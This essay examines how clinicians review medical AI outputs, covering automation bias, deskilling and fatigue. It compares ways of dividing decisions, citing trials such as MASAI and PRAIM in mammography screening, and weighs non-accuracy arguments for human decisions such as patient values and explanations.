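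Suppose one patient in ten has a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a faint shadow that multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. The software has detected the same shadow, and its score also multiplies the odds by four. If she counts both, she gets odds of 16 to 9, or 64%, and reports a disease that the patient probably doesn't have. The shadow is only one piece of evidence, so the correct probability is still close to 31%.

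The experiment's results fit a mixture of these two errors. The AI's estimates improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. They also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident. On average, these gains and losses cancelled out. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, which reported that errors fell by 10 percentage points when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident.

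Radiologists did improve when they received the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Defenders of human review are therefore right that clinicians have useful information that the machine lacks. But the radiologists had trouble combining that information with the AI's estimate.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests why people reject correct advice from machines. People responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and simply approving the machine's answer feels wrong to them even when it would give the best results. People also underestimate a system's accuracy even after seeing the statistics, and may dismiss advice from an AI that they would accept from a person. If so, they may find a colleague's bad advice even harder to resist than a machine's.

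The experiment used an image classifier from 2019 and did not test what radiologists might learn from months of daily use. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that many more patients would benefit from a radiologist with AI if radiologists correctly combined their own reading with the AI's prediction. A newer classifier would not by itself correct the double counting, because radiologists make that error.

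Overreliance and aversion can occur together. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians using one AI system trusted a wrong output 67 times and distrusted a right one 37 times. Both errors would be expected from people who have difficulty telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones. Telling them to trust it more would reduce mistaken distrust but increase mistaken trust.

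### Rare errors

A more accurate machine is harder to review. If nearly every report is right, even a suspicious-looking one is probably right, so the reviewer needs stronger evidence before overriding it.

Suppose the radiologist is good enough at spotting errors that, when she sees a correct report and a wrong one side by side, she picks out the wrong one 86% of the time. At work, however, she sees one report at a time and must decide how suspicious it has to look before she overrides it. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, her best rule is to override only when what she sees is more than a/(1 − a) times as likely with a wrong report as with a right one, where a is the machine's accuracy. This threshold is 4 for a machine that is 80% accurate and 99 for one that is 99% accurate.

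The table shows what would happen over 1,000 yes-or-no reports if she followed this rule perfectly. It assumes that her suspicion follows a bell curve and that wrong reports look, on average, 1.5 standard deviations more suspicious than right ones.

| Machine's accuracy | Wrong reports | Wrong reports she fixes | Right reports she spoils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 86 (43%) | 38 |
| 95% | 50 | 6 (11%) | 3 |
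| 99% | 10 | 0.1 (1%) | 0.1 |

She is equally good at spotting errors in every row. With the 99% machine, her best strategy is to approve almost everything, so her review becomes a formality even though she has been neither lazy nor careless.

Real reviewers probably do worse than this. The US government's healthcare research agency, AHRQ, warns that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones, and that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI rarely makes mistakes. Their experience also gives them good reason to relax. In a randomised trial of AI for examining lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or about one in 44. It apparently prevented about four times as many errors, since pathologists using it got the diagnosis right in 477 readings that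 they had got wrong without it.

Errors were far more common in the experiments on automation bias. They affected 12 of 40 test mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues and three of six cases in the Pakistani trial. Clinicians who see an error only once a day or once a week may be less suspicious and catch a smaller share of errors.

Reviewers can still detect rare problems. Breast screening readers in England find most cancers, although fewer than one woman in 100 has one, and the share they find did not fall during long sessions. They do this partly by recalling several healthy women for every woman with cancer. Someone reviewing a machine's reports could be similarly cautious. If missing a wrong report did ten times as much harm as spoiling a right one, the radiologist in the table should fix about 2 of the 99% machine's 10 errors, and would spoil about 11 right reports in doing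 so. A hospital would have to accept that most of her overrides were mistakes. This caution works in screening because further tests usually clear the healthy women, but it would work less well for a decision to operate.

### Too little time to disagree

Review can also become a formality when the reviewer has too little time. Suppose a radiologist needs four minutes to read a scan properly, so she can read 120 in an eight-hour shift. The hospital buys software that drafts the reports and raises her target to 240. If signing a report without reading the scan takes her half a minute, she can read only about 103 scans properly and must sign the other 137 reports unchecked to meet the target. She can then catch at most about 43% of the software's errors, however skilled she is, unless she can guess which reports need attention.

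Hospitals often buy such software to save clinicians' time. But if a person must check every case, the time saved comes partly from examining each one less thoroughly than she would when diagnosing it herself. Careful use of AI may even take longer than working alone. In an earlier version of the study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists with AI took longer over their assessments than those without it, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis*. A target that assumes AI will speed up the work therefore discourages the careful reading that would make review worthwhile.

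Agreeing is also usually quicker than disagreeing. A radiologist can accept a report with one click, but to override it she may have to write a new one, explain her reasons and perhaps call the emergency team. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more often when its output is harder to check independently. A similar problem arises with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps and stop to ask permission. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who keep receiving such requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Doctors who sign insurance denials in bulk may face the same pressure.

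Gitau (2026) notes in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that the bone marrow laboratories with the most to gain from AI may be the least able to check it. They want the software because specialists are scarce and short of time, but time pressure is one of the conditions in which people defer to a machine too readily.

More time does not fully solve the problem. The physicians in Pakistan averaged twelve and a half minutes per case, much longer than many real appointments, and bad advice still lowered their scores. Working quickly is not always harmful either, since English mammogram readers sped up during a session without missing a larger share of cancers. But a reviewer who never opens the scan cannot catch errors, so a hospital that wants real review has to set a target that leaves time for it.

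### Losing skill through disuse

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that occurs when a machine takes over the work that maintained it. It weakens review because a radiologist who can no longer find a faint bleed unaided will not notice when the software misses one.

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. The clinics switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least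 one in 22.4% of the 648 patients examined without AI.

The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a drop of this size within months is alarming. But the study was observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods it compared. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. The doctors may have been rushing, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection of the bowel took. Two of the clinics had high detection rates at the start, and some of their decline may have been a return to normal.

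The results with AI are another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found without it earlier. Relying on the AI may have made the doctors search less carefully even when it was on, but the rate would also have fallen if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time for each. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

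A later study found neither the same decline nor a lasting improvement in doctors' skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. It measured the percentage of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between individual doctors, their rates before and after were about the same.

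This trial was prospective and followed the same doctors for longer, but they all went through the phases in the same order, and some inexperienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies at the end. Mori worked on both studies, so the conflicting results do not come from rival research groups. A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), covered 2021 to 2023 at a single centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. Doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline there either.

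The case for lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore weak so far. It may be stronger for a reviewer who mainly approves reports, because a doctor using AI during a colonoscopy still steers the instrument and searches the bowel herself. Trainees could be affected most because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, people who rely on AI while learning a task may never develop the knowledge needed to take over from it. A study of doctors with decades of practice cannot rule this out.

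### The tired reviewer

People often cite clinicians' fatigue as a reason to automate diagnosis, but it can also weaken the case for human review, because the same tired clinicians would do the reviewing. Suppose a rested radiologist fixes 40% of the software's errors and changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the software is 90% accurate, she fixes 40 errors in 1,000 scans and introduces 27, so her review helps. If tiredness halves the share of errors she fixes and changes nothing else, she fixes only 20 and still introduces 27, so her review does more harm than good.

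Tiredness might also make her less willing to disagree. If she spoiled only 1% of right answers, she would spoil 9 and fix 20, so her review would still help. It is uncertain which effect is larger in practice. The register entry for the trial in Pakistan, *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, lists fatigue during long shifts among the factors that may make physicians accept AI advice uncritically. However, the trial did not compare tired physicians with rested ones. AHRQ warns that automation bias is worse under time pressure or a high workload.

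A hospital could have a rested radiologist in another time zone review the machine's readings of its night scans. But that radiologist could also read the scans herself, so fatigue would no longer be a reason to automate the diagnosis. An argument for automation is therefore inconsistent if it compares the machine with an exhausted clinician but assumes that an alert one will check its work.

Fatigue may still be a good reason to give a clinician AI advice. The less accurate she is at five in the morning, the more she could gain from following a good system. But as she gains more from following it, her approval gives patients less protection when the system is wrong.

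### What changes reviewers' behaviour

Training has not prevented automation bias. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically, and they still lost 14 points. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so training may have reduced the loss. Practice with immediate feedback is more promising in principle, but the evidence from pooled experiments is tentative, and clinicians often learn the right answer late or never.

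Explanations have been disappointing too. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians scored 61.7% with the biased AI alone and 63.9% when it also explained its answers, a difference that was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. A language model can produce persuasive reasons for a wrong answer.

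Two studies found no sign that clinicians perform better when they commit to a judgement before seeing the machine's answer, though doing so should keep that answer from steering their first impression. In one version of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists always assessed each X-ray without AI first, and the researchers found no sign that the order affected the quality of diagnoses. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues did no better when they answered before the AI than when they answered after it. A first judgement does leave a record, so a hospital can see whether a clinician abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the software's answer.

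Warnings about particular answers have worked better. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that again contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians were also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and saw a traffic light beside each recommendation, coloured according to ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range from 1.4 to 13.9.

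Unlike general advice to trust the machine more or less, the traffic light gives physicians a clue about which answers to doubt. But other models may spot planted errors more easily than natural ones, because they might make the natural ones themselves. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that when an AI withheld its uncertain outputs, automation bias did less harm overall but false negatives increased.

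A reliable traffic light would also undermine the case for having a physician check every answer. If it flagged most of the wrong answers, the hospital could send only the flagged answers to a physician and let the rest take effect without review.

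## Ways to divide a decision between clinician and machine

A hospital could divide diagnosis between physicians and software in several ways. It could send a physician only the flagged answers, show the radiologist the software's answer for every scan, have the two read each scan separately, or let the software choose which scans need two readers. A rule that a person must stay in the loop permits some of these arrangements and forbids others, and the permitted ones differ greatly in which errors people can catch.

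### Advice on every case

In the most common arrangement, the radiologist looks at the scan and the software's output, then decides. The results depend on whether she can tell good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people do this, using 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgements by 1,229 people. Two datasets were about skin cancer and two about growths seen during colonoscopy. The rest were about online reviews, faked videos, news headlines and whether offenders would be rearrested.

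People's own judgement differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. In those cases, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. At these rates, the advice would correct about 71 wrong answers and make about 26 right ones wrong in every 1,000 cases, a net gain of 45 correct answers. Following the AI every time would have gained about 80.

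### Separate readings and a tiebreaker

Berger and colleagues propose an alternative called the hybrid confirmation tree. The radiologist reads the scan without seeing the software's answer. If the two answers match, that answer stands, and if they differ, a second radiologist decides. For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote among two radiologists and the software, but the second radiologist is needed only when the first two answers differ.

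Let h be the chance that each person is right alone and a the machine's accuracy. If all their errors are unrelated, then

accuracy = ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The first term covers cases that the first person and the machine both get right. In the second, the two people outvote a wrong machine, and in the third, the machine and the tiebreaker outvote a wrong first person. Rearranging the formula shows that the tree beats the machine alone only when

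(h/(1 − h))² > a/(1 − a)

Two radiologists who are each right 80% of the time give four right answers for each wrong one. Squaring that ratio gives 16 to 1, so they would improve on any machine with an accuracy below 16/17, or about 94%. With a 90% machine, the tree would be right 92.8% of the time. To improve on the 99.9% machine in Emanuel's example, the radiologists would each have to be right about 97% of the time.

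To test the tree, Berger and colleagues took the answers people had given without AI, paired them in every possible way, and worked out what each pair and the AI would have decided. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. Tiebreakers, who have no earlier answer of their own to defend, sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, about twice as often as people who received the same right answer as advice.

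When the AI was wrong, the tree was right 12 percentage points less often than people with advice. Tiebreakers rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time, because people and the AI tended to get the same cases wrong, so the formula above is too optimistic. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A hospital worried about a particular machine error, such as a missed bleed, should therefore check how the tree handles that error before adopting it for its average accuracy.

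The tree also works well only if the people are competent. In the hotel review dataset, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so the formula gives the tree an accuracy of only about 69%. This was also the only dataset in which some groups of people did better than the tree when the AI explained its advice.

Tiebreakers had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. This means more work for a hospital that uses one radiologist per scan, but less for a screening programme that already uses two. A hospital could also reserve its best clinicians for the disagreements. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the weakest third of participants did 17 points better in a tree with a strong tiebreaker than with AI advice.

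Nobody in this study actually made decisions using the tree. A real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and the software had disagreed, and would see mostly hard cases, which might make them more careful or more tired.

The closest live test is ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women in which two radiologists and an AI each examined the same mammograms. The radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Suspicious scans went to a meeting where radiologists could see the AI's findings, so the final decisions were not fully independent of the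 AI.

A majority vote works less well when there are hundreds of possible answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine ranked lists of diagnoses instead. It is the study behind the Max Planck Society's report that people and AI make different mistakes. The researchers used 40,762 lists from physicians on 2,133 written cases and asked five language models for lists on the same cases. Their software converted each diagnosis to a standard medical code, so that two names for one disease counted as the same answer. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, and lists from more accurate sources counted for more.

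Adding one physician's list of possible diagnoses to a model's list improved the results for all five models, even though four of them were better than the average physician. When a model's list left out the right diagnosis, one physician's list included it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. The combined lists of five physicians included it in 55% to 65% of those cases.

Adding a physician helped the best model least. All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, so a physician would probably add less to a current model. Zöller and colleagues also expect smaller gains in ordinary practice, because the cases came from a platform whose editors may have chosen them for their teaching value.

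The physicians in this scheme contribute opinions, but none of them approves the combined list, which could even begin with a diagnosis that no physician put first. The scheme would therefore satisfy a rule that a person must approve each decision only if somebody signed the list afterwards, and that person would again be reviewing a machine's output.

### Letting the machine decide the clear cases

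Under deferral, the machine decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. Suppose the software estimates the probability p that a head scan shows a bleed. If missing a bleed does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, clearing the scan has an expected harm of pM and reporting a bleed has an expected harm of (1 − p)F. The software would choose the option with the smaller expected harm. It should defer to the radiologist when that harm exceeds the harm expected from her own errors on such scans plus the cost of her time.

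This usually gives two thresholds. The software clears scans below the lower one, reports a bleed above the upper one, and defers everything in between. A cautious hospital might use only the lower threshold, so a radiologist still checks every suspected bleed.

The table shows how the choice of threshold affects the results for 10,000 scans, 500 of which contain a bleed. All the numbers are invented. The radiologist finds 90% of the bleeds in the scans she reads.

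| The software clears scans scored below | Scans she reads | Bleeds the software misses | Bleeds she misses | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic clearing | 10,000 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 17 | 48 | 65 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 140 |

The first 4,000 scans she stops reading add about two missed bleeds. The next 3,000 add 13 or 14, and the 2,000 after that add about 75. The hospital's choice of threshold therefore determines how many missed bleeds it accepts in return for her time, so the choice is not purely technical.

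Deferral could also reduce the total if she used the time well. At the 0.1% threshold, she would need to find slightly more than 90% of the remaining bleeds to make up for the two the software missed. At the 1% threshold, she would need to find just over 93%.

Deferral also makes rare errors less of a problem for the reviewer. With the 1% threshold, bleeds make up 16% of the scans she reads instead of 5%. The software is also least reliable on the scans she reads, so she needs much less skill at spotting its errors for her involvement to help.

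### When the machine's confidence is wrong

All of this assumes the software is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often bleeds occur. About one in 100 of the scans it scores at 1% should show a bleed.

Suppose the hospital adopts the 0.1% threshold, but its patients are older than those in the training data and the software scores their risk too low. The software clears 20 scans that show bleeds instead of the expected 2, and no radiologist opens them. If it scores risk too high, it defers scans it could safely have cleared, and the hospital saves less time than expected.

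A ranking test like the one in the Michigan sepsis study would not reveal the fault, because the scans would still be in the same order if every score were ten times too low.

Spot checks are not much better. If a radiologist read a random 400 of the 4,000 cleared scans, the sample would have about a one in eight chance of containing none of the 20 missed bleeds. The hospital would do better to follow up all cleared patients and review the scans of those later found to have a bleed, though by then those patients may already have been harmed.

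Thresholds also need checking when the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. A rule that flags mammograms with the top score would therefore catch more of the screen-detected cancers after the update, but would still not flag most interval cancers.

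### Fewer readers in Sweden

Breast screening provides the best evidence on using a machine to sort cases, because European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The main trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked.

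The software gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to read the images before turning on the software's marks around suspicious areas. MASAI therefore combined sorting with advice, and its results cannot show how much each contributed.

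| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The last three rows come from the trial's final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would rise by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the results ruled out a rise of that size but did not show a reduction.

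The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, and many were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some may never have caused harm, and detecting those also raises the measured sensitivity. Results from later screening rounds should help to distinguish the harmless cancers from those worth finding early.

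MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist with this software can safely replace two for most women, but it didn't test replacing both, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. The radiologists also often disagreed with the software. The software flagged about 1.2% of the examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling them all would have brought back about 400 more women for tests, in a trial arm with 772 false alarms in total.

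The readers were also unusually experienced. Eleven of the 16 read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and all but two had more than five years' experience. A programme with less experienced readers might lose more by removing the second reader.

The software's makers had set it to put about a tenth of examinations in each score group, but only 7.2% received a score of 10, so about 1,500 fewer women had a second reader than the design implied. No harm is visible in the results, but a hospital that copied the design would need to watch for the same shortfall.

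### Scans tagged as normal in Germany

PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, comes closer to testing what would happen without human readers. It covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, and its "safety net" warned radiologists when they had just judged a very suspicious examination to be normal. Two radiologists still examined every woman's mammograms, and at least one of them used the software for 260,739 women.

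After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and the recall rates were about the same. The safety net led to 204 of the cancer diagnoses. Radiologists accepted about half of the safety net warnings they saw.

PRAIM was not randomised, and radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination. Some used it for the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. The results held up under several other methods of analysis, but they are less secure than MASAI's. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the software.

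Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. The AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group. The radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read.

The loss is so small because radiologists in the AI group found only 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged as normal, and they recalled 1,905 women to find them. If both radiologists took the average of 39 seconds per scan, the reading took about 3,400 hours, or roughly 170 hours for each cancer. A programme short of radiologists could probably find more cancers by using that time elsewhere.

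But 20 is a minimum, because it leaves out any cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed, and the published results did not include interval cancers. The tag may also have made radiologists less careful. In the control group, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had also tagged as normal. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36 rather than 20. The difference could be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their viewer, but it is also what we would expect if they looked less closely at scans the software had already cleared.

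Even 36 cancers would be few compared with the 1,679 in the AI group. PRAIM is therefore a good reason to run a randomised trial in which radiologists do not read the lowest-risk scans. It cannot replace that trial, because it only calculated how an automated programme would perform.

NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a much larger British trial, planned to include nearly 700,000 women, that will test whether most mammograms need one specialist instead of two. Every scan will still go to a specialist, so this trial does not test AI reading scans alone either.

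Sorting can also add work where it is useful. In a Swedish trial at Karolinska, software flagged 7.6% of women with clear mammograms as at high risk of a missed cancer, according to UA.News' *Sweden*. Offering some of them an MRI reduced late detection from 26 to 5 per 1,000 women. The trial randomised only 1,315 women, so these rates are based on few cancers.

### What each arrangement leaves unchecked

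| Arrangement | Who sees which case | Errors that can pass unseen | Practice for clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | One clinician sees every case with the machine's answer | Machine errors that the clinician accepts | Every case, but rarely without help |
| Separate readings with a tiebreaker | One clinician sees every case; a second sees disagreements | Errors that the first clinician and the machine share | Every case, without help |
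| Deferral | A clinician sees only the cases the machine passes on | The machine's confident errors | Mostly hard cases |
| Sorting, as in MASAI | One clinician sees every case; a second sees high-risk ones | Low-scored cancers that the only reader misses | All kinds of case, but fewer of them |

Deferral is the only arrangement in the table that lets the machine decide some cases alone, so a strict human-in-the-loop rule would forbid only deferral. It also has the most serious weakness, because nobody looks at the cases where the machine is confident and wrong. But having a person look at every case does not fix this if she trusts the machine's "normal" tag and spends only a few seconds on the scan.

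The arrangements also affect how much practice clinicians get. If MASAI's radiologists divided the smaller workload as before, one who used to read 5,000 examinations a year would read about 2,800. A programme could keep each radiologist's reading volume up by employing fewer radiologists, but it would then have fewer people to call on. Under deferral, experienced radiologists would keep practising on difficult scans, but trainees would see few of the ordinary scans they need to learn what normal looks like.

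Berger and colleagues suggest that separate readings may protect skills better, because people keep making diagnoses without seeing the machine's answer. That is plausible, but their datasets do not cover anyone for long enough to test it.

A hospital needs those skills whenever the software stops working. In MASAI, the software failed to score 368 examinations, and radiologists could read them in the usual way because they were still reading mammograms every day.

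## Reasons for a human decision other than accuracy

Suppose a machine makes the wrong decision in 2% of cases and a clinician in 5%, and that having the clinician review the machine's decisions would make them less accurate. May a hospital or a patient still insist that the clinician decide?

The hospital's rule affects people who had no say in it. Among 1,000 patients, it leads to 50 wrong decisions instead of 20, so the hospital needs a reason that justifies 30 extra errors. Several reasons might justify that many short delays in treating gout, but very few would justify that many missed bleeds in the skull.

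A patient who asks for the clinician takes the extra risk herself. Adults may refuse an operation that would probably save their lives, so it is hard to see why they should not be allowed to choose a doctor who is slightly less accurate than a machine. Her choice can still make other patients wait longer when doctors are scarce.

The hospital might also doubt that the 5% applies to its own staff. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Alex John London warns that professionals routinely overestimate their skill at such predictions and undervalue statistical methods. A hospital that thinks its doctors are an exception should test whether they are.

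If the figures are correct, the hospital's rule needs a justification other than accuracy. The reasons usually given are the patient's values, the need for an explanation, respect, and trust. Another is having someone to hold accountable, but that depends on whom the law would blame.

### The patient's values

The argument from values applies mainly to treatment:

1. The best treatment depends on what the patient cares about as well as on the disease.
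2. A diagnosis does not contain that information.
3. Only a clinician can find it out and give it proper weight.
4. Therefore, a clinician must choose or approve the treatment.

In CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, Andrew Parsons, a doctor at the University of Virginia, illustrates the first two steps with two patients, Marcus and Tomas, who are both 68 and have the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can have surgery or radiation now, which may cause incontinence and affect sexual function, or monitor the cancer with regular tests and treat it only if it grows. In a study of more than 82,000 men with early prostate cancer, fewer than 3 in 100 died of it within 15 years, whichever option they chose, but the cancer was about twice as likely to spread in men who chose monitoring. Marcus is otherwise healthy and cannot bear to live with an untreated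 cancer, so he chooses treatment. Tomas has advanced heart failure and has seen radiation leave a friend diminished, so he chooses monitoring.

Part of the difference between the two men is medical. Tomas's heart failure is in his records, so a program could work out that it threatens him more than the tumour does. But even if Tomas had a healthy heart, he might dread the side effects more than the cancer, and no scan or biopsy would reveal that.

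In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) saw Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments, as a threat to patients' autonomy. The ranking was based on how long patients survived without the disease. This assumed that every patient's priority was a longer life, and both doctor and patient could miss the assumption. A doctor could still discuss the list with the patient afterwards, but McDougall considers that too late, because the patient's values should determine the order of the list.

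A yes-or-no diagnosis can also hide a value judgement. Suppose software estimates a 5% chance that a mammogram shows cancer. As with deferral, the threshold for acting depends on how bad each kind of error is. A woman who considers a missed cancer 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy should want the biopsy, because her threshold is about 2% (1 in 51). A woman who considers it only 10 times as bad should not want it, because her threshold is about 9% (1 in 11). If the software's makers set one threshold for everybody, one of these women gets the wrong recommendation, even though the 5% estimate is correct for both.

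Some philosophers therefore want the software either to show the probability or to adjust its recommendation to how much risk the patient will accept. She could fill in a questionnaire beforehand, like those that financial advisers give investors.

The argument's third step is its weak point. Current language models can also elicit patients' values in conversation, which Watson for Oncology did not do. Clinicians often fail to ask about those values. McDougall cites a review by Couët and colleagues, which found that few clinicians consistently try to involve patients in decisions and even fewer adjust care to patients' preferences. Relatives who speak for an unconscious patient also often guess the patient's preferences wrongly. A radiologist who reads mammograms applies her own threshold without meeting the women.

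Ezio Di Nucci made a different objection to McDougall, in an exchange that Debrabander and Mertes (2021) revisit in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*. He argued that she confused advice with a decision, because a patient remains free to ignore a ranked list. That is true in principle, but people tend to follow confident advice, and a patient with a new cancer diagnosis may be in no state to ask what the ranking assumes.

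Defenders of the clinician can reply that asking patients about their values is only part of the job. Many patients have no settled view about incontinence or a slightly higher risk of death, and work out what they want while talking it through. They may also change their minds as the illness progresses. Parsons thinks a good doctor can keep returning to these questions with the patient in a way that AI cannot. That may be true of a doctor who has known Tomas for years, but it is less likely if they met ten minutes ago.

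A more worrying problem is whose values the machine would serve. Wachter (2026) points out in *Healthcare's Alignment Problem* that patients, clinicians, hospitals and insurers often want different things. According to *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a model might closely match the choices of most insurers but depart from those of most patients. The article describes a proposed label showing how each model handles a standard set of value-laden cases. Doctors have conflicts of interest too, such as fees for operating, but a patient can ask a second doctor with a different employer. If one company's model advises most hospitals, a second opinion may come from the same model.

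Even so, the argument does not establish that a clinician must approve the treatment. If values are what matter, the patient should decide. When Tomas chooses monitoring after a machine has explained both options, a person has made the decision, and a doctor's approval would not make it reflect his values any better. McDougall herself wants "value-flexible" machines that respond to each patient's goals and help clinicians discuss them.

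The argument is also weak where nearly everyone wants the same thing. Most people with a fresh bleed in the skull want doctors to find it, so the radiologist reading the scan does not need to know much about their values.

### Reasons that a patient can question

People who face a serious decision usually want to know why. One argument turns this into a requirement for a human decision:

1. A patient is owed reasons for a high-stakes decision, in a form that she can question.
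2. Some learned systems are "black boxes", whose workings even their designers cannot follow, so they cannot provide such reasons.
3. A clinician can.
4. Therefore, a clinician must make the decision.

In 2019, London challenged the third step, arguing that medicine often relies on treatments that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. They were justified in prescribing both because there was evidence that the drugs helped. A doctor's judgement about an individual patient can be just as opaque, since it draws on years of experience that she cannot fully put into words.

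A convincing explanation can also cause harm when it is wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to breast cancer operations that remove much less tissue, because they reasoned that it would leave less cancer behind to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. London concluded that a system's tested accuracy matters more than whether anyone can explain it, and that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless it brings patients some benefit that offsets the errors.

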